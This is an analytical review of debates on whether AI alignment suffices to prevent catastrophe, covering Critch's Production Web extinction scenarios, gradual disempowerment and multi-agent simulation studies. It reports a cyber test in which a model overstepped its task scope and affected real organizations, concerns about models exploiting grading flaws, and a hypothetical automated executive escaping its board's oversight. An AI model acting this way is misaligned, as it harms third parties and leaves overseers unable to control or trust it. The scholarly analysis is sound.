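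It is less clear how much the research sped up the arrival of powerful AI. In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF, arguing that researchers needed a basic method in place before they could study its deeper failures. He thought that companies would have adopted RLHF without him and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A critic replied that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor. Christiano guessed that the whole ChatGPT release had sped up AI development by one to four weeks, while his critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

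Even the critic's estimate is short compared with the years that treaties usually take, though many such advances could add up. If, as Christiano argues, other people would soon have developed RLHF, his team did little to hasten powerful AI, but it also did less for safety than the technique's importance suggests. That fits Critch's score of 1 out of 10 better than it fits his worry about treaties.

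Nielsen draws a harsher conclusion than Critch. He calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it as they grow. It makes superintelligence easier to develop commercially but does nothing about the dangerous power superintelligence would confer. Militaries and criminals can also adapt the same techniques to build systems with fewer restrictions. Nielsen compares the field to a swimmer with weak arms who builds them up, but keeps going until the extra muscle slows him down. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

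Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that alignment is what matters if a single superintelligence ends up in control. Nielsen agreed that alignment would be important in that case, but answered that the market will probably supply plenty of it. He therefore shares Critch's premise that companies will produce enough alignment by themselves.

### Whether companies have solved alignment

By late 2026, companies had not done so. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most language models then in use "pretty well aligned", but was still very worried about future ones.

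Some later evidence comes from a test of hacking skills in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases, so the rate doesn't indicate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The test does show that a leading company had not trained the model to stay within its instructions when those safeguards were absent.

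In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited abilities will stop being a reason for reassurance if the models keep improving.

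The review is also relevant to Holtman's objection. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it asked for no redactions. A law could give outside reviewers better access without any new technology. But the reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and better access alone would not fix those methods.

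Alignment training remains unreliable. Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Lindsey's team now prioritizes interpretability research that serves alignment by inspecting a model's internal activity to catch misbehavior and explain its causes. Critch scored interpretability at 8.

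Christiano was pessimistic in 2026. Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. This is one expert's judgment, and he has long considered alignment important, but he also helped invent the kind of training he was criticizing.

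Evidence from 2026 weakens the marginal-value claim but does not refute it. Critch forecast that by 2030 preference learning would score 0 out of 10 for neglect, meaning that technical progress would have caught up with what he thought necessary. With four years left, companies can make models polite and useful enough to sell, but they cannot yet ensure that the models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Critch's argument is strongest for failures that customers notice and much weaker for rare or hidden ones, which do not stop a company from releasing a product. Outside researchers might not be able to fix those failures in time either, given the slow progress inside the companies.

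### A demand for more time

Critch's concern about losing time for treaties has since become a governance demand. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The letter fits Critch's account of how technical work can help governance, because governments can more easily dismiss a slowdown as impossible when the tools for it do not exist. The letter also suggests a limit to Holtman's argument. A government can use paperwork and auditors to inspect companies on its own territory, but before it slows them down, it will want a way to check that foreign rivals have slowed down too.

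## Whether aligned systems could still bring about extinction

Christiano asked why existing institutions could not use aligned AI to govern well, and Critch replied that making every individual more powerful would not automatically make society safer. He acknowledged that a very well aligned system might redesign itself to be fairer and easier for outsiders to inspect, since its users would benefit. But he wanted developers to build in these qualities from the start instead of hoping that the systems would add them. Critch also adopted the existing term "structural risk" for the danger he had in mind, which arises from how actors are positioned relative to one another rather than from one actor's malice or error.

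In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, from March 2021, Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. His 2020 post had not described how people would die.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a social process that tends to run its course no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments.

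Critch thinks there could be routes to extinction that aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop. Changing the conditions under which all the companies operate might even be easier, just as talking a whole group of friends out of going to a restaurant may be easier than keeping one of them away.

His main example is the Production Web. The first version goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival companies turn it into software that manages staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
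2. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers. Together they can operate without anything from companies outside the network.
3. One of them develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies.
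4. Each company roughly maximizes production in its sector, and people enjoy very cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, because consumers are doing well.
5. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives threaten their survival, they depend on the companies and cannot stop them.
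6. Industry gradually uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones have to loosen theirs or lose influence. In a fourth, software organizations make deals in a new digital currency and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year.

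All four versions end in extinction because competition eliminates slower producers, whoever they are. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations the way a thermostat does. He sees two ways to intervene. Developers could give every system strong preferences against human extinction, and society could reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He calls both valuable and "arguably necessary".

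The variants illustrate robustness but are not evidence of it, because Critch wrote their endings as well as their beginnings. They also all assume that efficient firms win quickly. One reader who greatly admired the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation.

Critch's "flash war" is a simpler case of structural risk. Two countries each set up a system to detect attacks and adopt a policy of all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone, whether a machine or a human officer gives the order to retaliate. Critch agrees that more reliable detection would help, but the false alarm is fatal only because the countries distrust each other and rely on threats of annihilation.

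### Whether the companies in the story are aligned

Vanessa Kosoy objected that the management software and automated firms in the Production Web are not aligned with their own users and owners, which would make the scenario an ordinary alignment failure involving many machines. Kosoy accepted that aligned systems with different users could fall into a tragedy of the commons, in which the parties' individually sensible choices together ruin something they all share. But Kosoy argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design more cooperative AI, so solving single/single alignment might be enough.

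Christiano made a similar objection in more detail. An aligned firm would also automate, trade and produce efficiently, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked how that purpose could disappear if every machine in the firm had it. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned systems ought to work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories. He also wondered why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

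Critch replied that he treats alignment as a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every company's board would like the other boards to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

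Christiano called this a central case of misalignment. Alignment research tries to prevent a system from drifting away from what its owners really want while keeping them happy with each decision.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it also depends on what the chief executive knows. If it foresees that the company's course will kill the board members and says nothing, it is misaligned even by Critch's definition. If it doesn't foresee this, it has intent alignment but not impact alignment, because it is trying to serve the board and failing. Full alignment is compatible with the disaster only if the system warns the board clearly and the board continues because it fears its rivals. The warning in Critch's account is much milder, and nobody tells the board members that they will die.

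Critch made a larger concession when he agreed with Rohin Shah that the Production Web story depends on both poor alignment and poor coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either problem. The story is therefore a weak example of the claim that alignment is not enough to prevent extinction, because good enough alignment would probably prevent this disaster. Critch also admitted that cheaper alignment would make boards less tempted to give up their checks, which counts against his low opinion of further alignment research.

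### Whether governments would stop the process

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued that governments would intervene even if company boards were reckless. He put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers, he said, already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, leaders would learn that they would die along with everyone else. They would be few enough to reach an agreement and could bear a large sacrifice. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers.

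Critch responded that there was at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over about three years because computer scientists had become more open to discussing such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

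These figures do not measure the danger from aligned AI. Critch's 10% is not conditional on alignment, so it can include races in which companies deploy misaligned systems. Shulman thought that a rebellion by software from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility, but that reasonably good alignment of each system with its user would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk".

Shulman's argument depends on leaders asking for good advice and acting on it. In a later discussion, a commenter gave the example of Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela but either didn't ask or didn't listen. Leaders might pay more attention to a threat to their own lives, but they would have to believe the warning early, while slowing down still seemed likely to give their rivals an advantage.

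Another participant described a possible flash war in which leaders and their AI systems all mean well. The leaders overestimate the systems' military judgement and let them make hair-trigger threats, which the systems sincerely recommend. The reply was that AI powerful enough to be given such authority should also be able to forecast the danger. That seems likely for a system that is good at everything, but leaders might assume a system is good at deterrence because it is good in other fields.

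### How fast careless owners would gain ground

Christiano also doubted that competition would work quickly enough to matter. Owners who spend part of their income on human needs save less than owners who reinvest nearly everything, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He said that if the average savings rate were 99% and his own were 95%, his share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

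The loss is smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to saving:

Growth of the saver's wealth = 10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900-fold

Remaining share = 6,900/10,000 ≈ 69% of the original share

The saver therefore loses about a third of their original share while becoming 6,900 times richer. The share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold. The loss is slow relative to growth but could still happen quickly, since an economy that doubled every year would grow 10,000-fold in a little over 13 years.

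The calculation assumes that everyone earns the same return on savings. Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he expected firms that ignored human values to gain an early advantage. If concern for people also reduced the saver's return by a tenth, the saver's wealth would grow only about 2,850-fold and the share would fall by 72%.

Christiano asked why ignoring human values would bring higher returns. Critch suggested that the parts of rival companies devoted to production would cooperate better than the people in charge did. Christiano didn't see why, since an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch's example was two monopolies that agree to charge each other less. But any two firms could make such a deal if both gained, including firms that take care of people.

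### Gradual disempowerment

In 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, classified society-wide risks from AI by whose actions cause them, whether those actors are united, and whether they intend the harm. Their scheme includes harm from unanticipated interactions among many systems. In 2024, Critch argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on how society uses it. Later that year, he explained that he had moved into healthcare technology because he feared that industries would gradually stop needing humans, and he hoped to strengthen an industry whose purpose is to care for people.

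*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Critch's co-author Krueger helped write, explains why institutions serve people now, an explanation missing from the Production Web. It uses "alignment" broadly, to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state, gives humans what they want.

In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they need human labor and thought. Pay for labor makes up about 60% of US economic output, and workers' spending helps determine what companies produce. If machines replace workers, people lose both their wages and their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and rich companies can use their money to shape laws and public opinion. Even history's worst regimes needed people, which limited how badly they could treat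 them, and AI could remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Of the two, only absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a different gradual scenario, proposed by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down political and economic systems until they are more likely to collapse.

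The strongest reply is that without misalignment, this process would concentrate power in a few people's hands rather than disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Aligned AI could invest for them, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. Presidents and chief executives could ask truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. The essay allows that everyone could lose power even if developers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

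This reply is more convincing about extinction than about existential catastrophes in general. A permanent tyranny run with obedient AI could still count as an existential catastrophe by Critch's definition. The essay also describes how everyone might still lose control. People might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, even while truthful systems remain available.

One of the paper's co-authors replied to critics that organizations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. A system can be perfectly aligned with a company or ministry that serves people much less well than it appears to. Critch's definition of alignment allows for this because it counts institutions as possible users. Christiano's objection is harder to apply here because he sees a firm's purpose as benefiting its shareholders.

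### Experiments with many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures, which drive the Production Web. In two experiments from 2026, language models produced collective harm on a small scale.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users with AI assistants. Each user has one of three models and tells it to be either selfish or collective-minded. The model writes a strategy in English and converts it into code, which plays a game for 20 rounds. Users tend to copy others who score higher, and the process repeats for 2,000 generations.

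In the public goods game, each player can keep one point or put it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. Everyone gets two points if all contribute and one point if nobody does. But in a group of 64, a player who contributes a point gets back only 2/64 of it. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that can collapse if they take too much.

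| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 4 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total score to 100% for the best. Most of the assistants in the large groups did what their users had asked. Users chose selfish behavior because it scored higher, so the harm mostly arose despite intent alignment. In the common pool game, however, groups of 64 Gemini assistants reached only 50% welfare even when every user had asked for collective behavior, so those assistants failed to achieve what their users wanted.

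Users in the simulation could tell one another which model and instruction they used and what they scored. But they could not make rules or punish anyone, they cared only about their scores, and their assistants could not communicate. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in 180 runs. In each run, four agents running the same model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. The researchers warned the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity but did not ask them to preserve it, and the agents could not communicate.

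Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much, they kept it healthy. In the hardest condition it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, so the agents had to cut their use or contribute more of their daytime surplus. They mostly did too little, and by rounds 5 to 7 the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest. Over the whole run, the reserve averaged 39% to 58% below that level, depending on the model.

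These agents were trying to follow their instructions but served their own goal badly. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if each round counted 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, they would deplete it about as much as the models did. The agents therefore had intent alignment at best. This supports Kosoy and Christiano more than Critch, because more farsighted agents could have avoided the damage by serving their own users better, without giving weight to each other's goals.

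Different instructions can also help. In a simulation of agents competing for computing power, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the system ran more efficiently when prompts told agents to put the system's rules above the quality of their own work, or to weigh both. But somebody has to make such an instruction apply to everyone, because a user who gives it alone may lose out to users who don't. Many collective-minded users lost out this way in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

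Who could do that varies in practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organization governs, agents that several organizations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, which has no central authority. An organization can change its own agents, but some failures that arise between agents are beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. The report also identifies risks that no existing actor is in a position to address.
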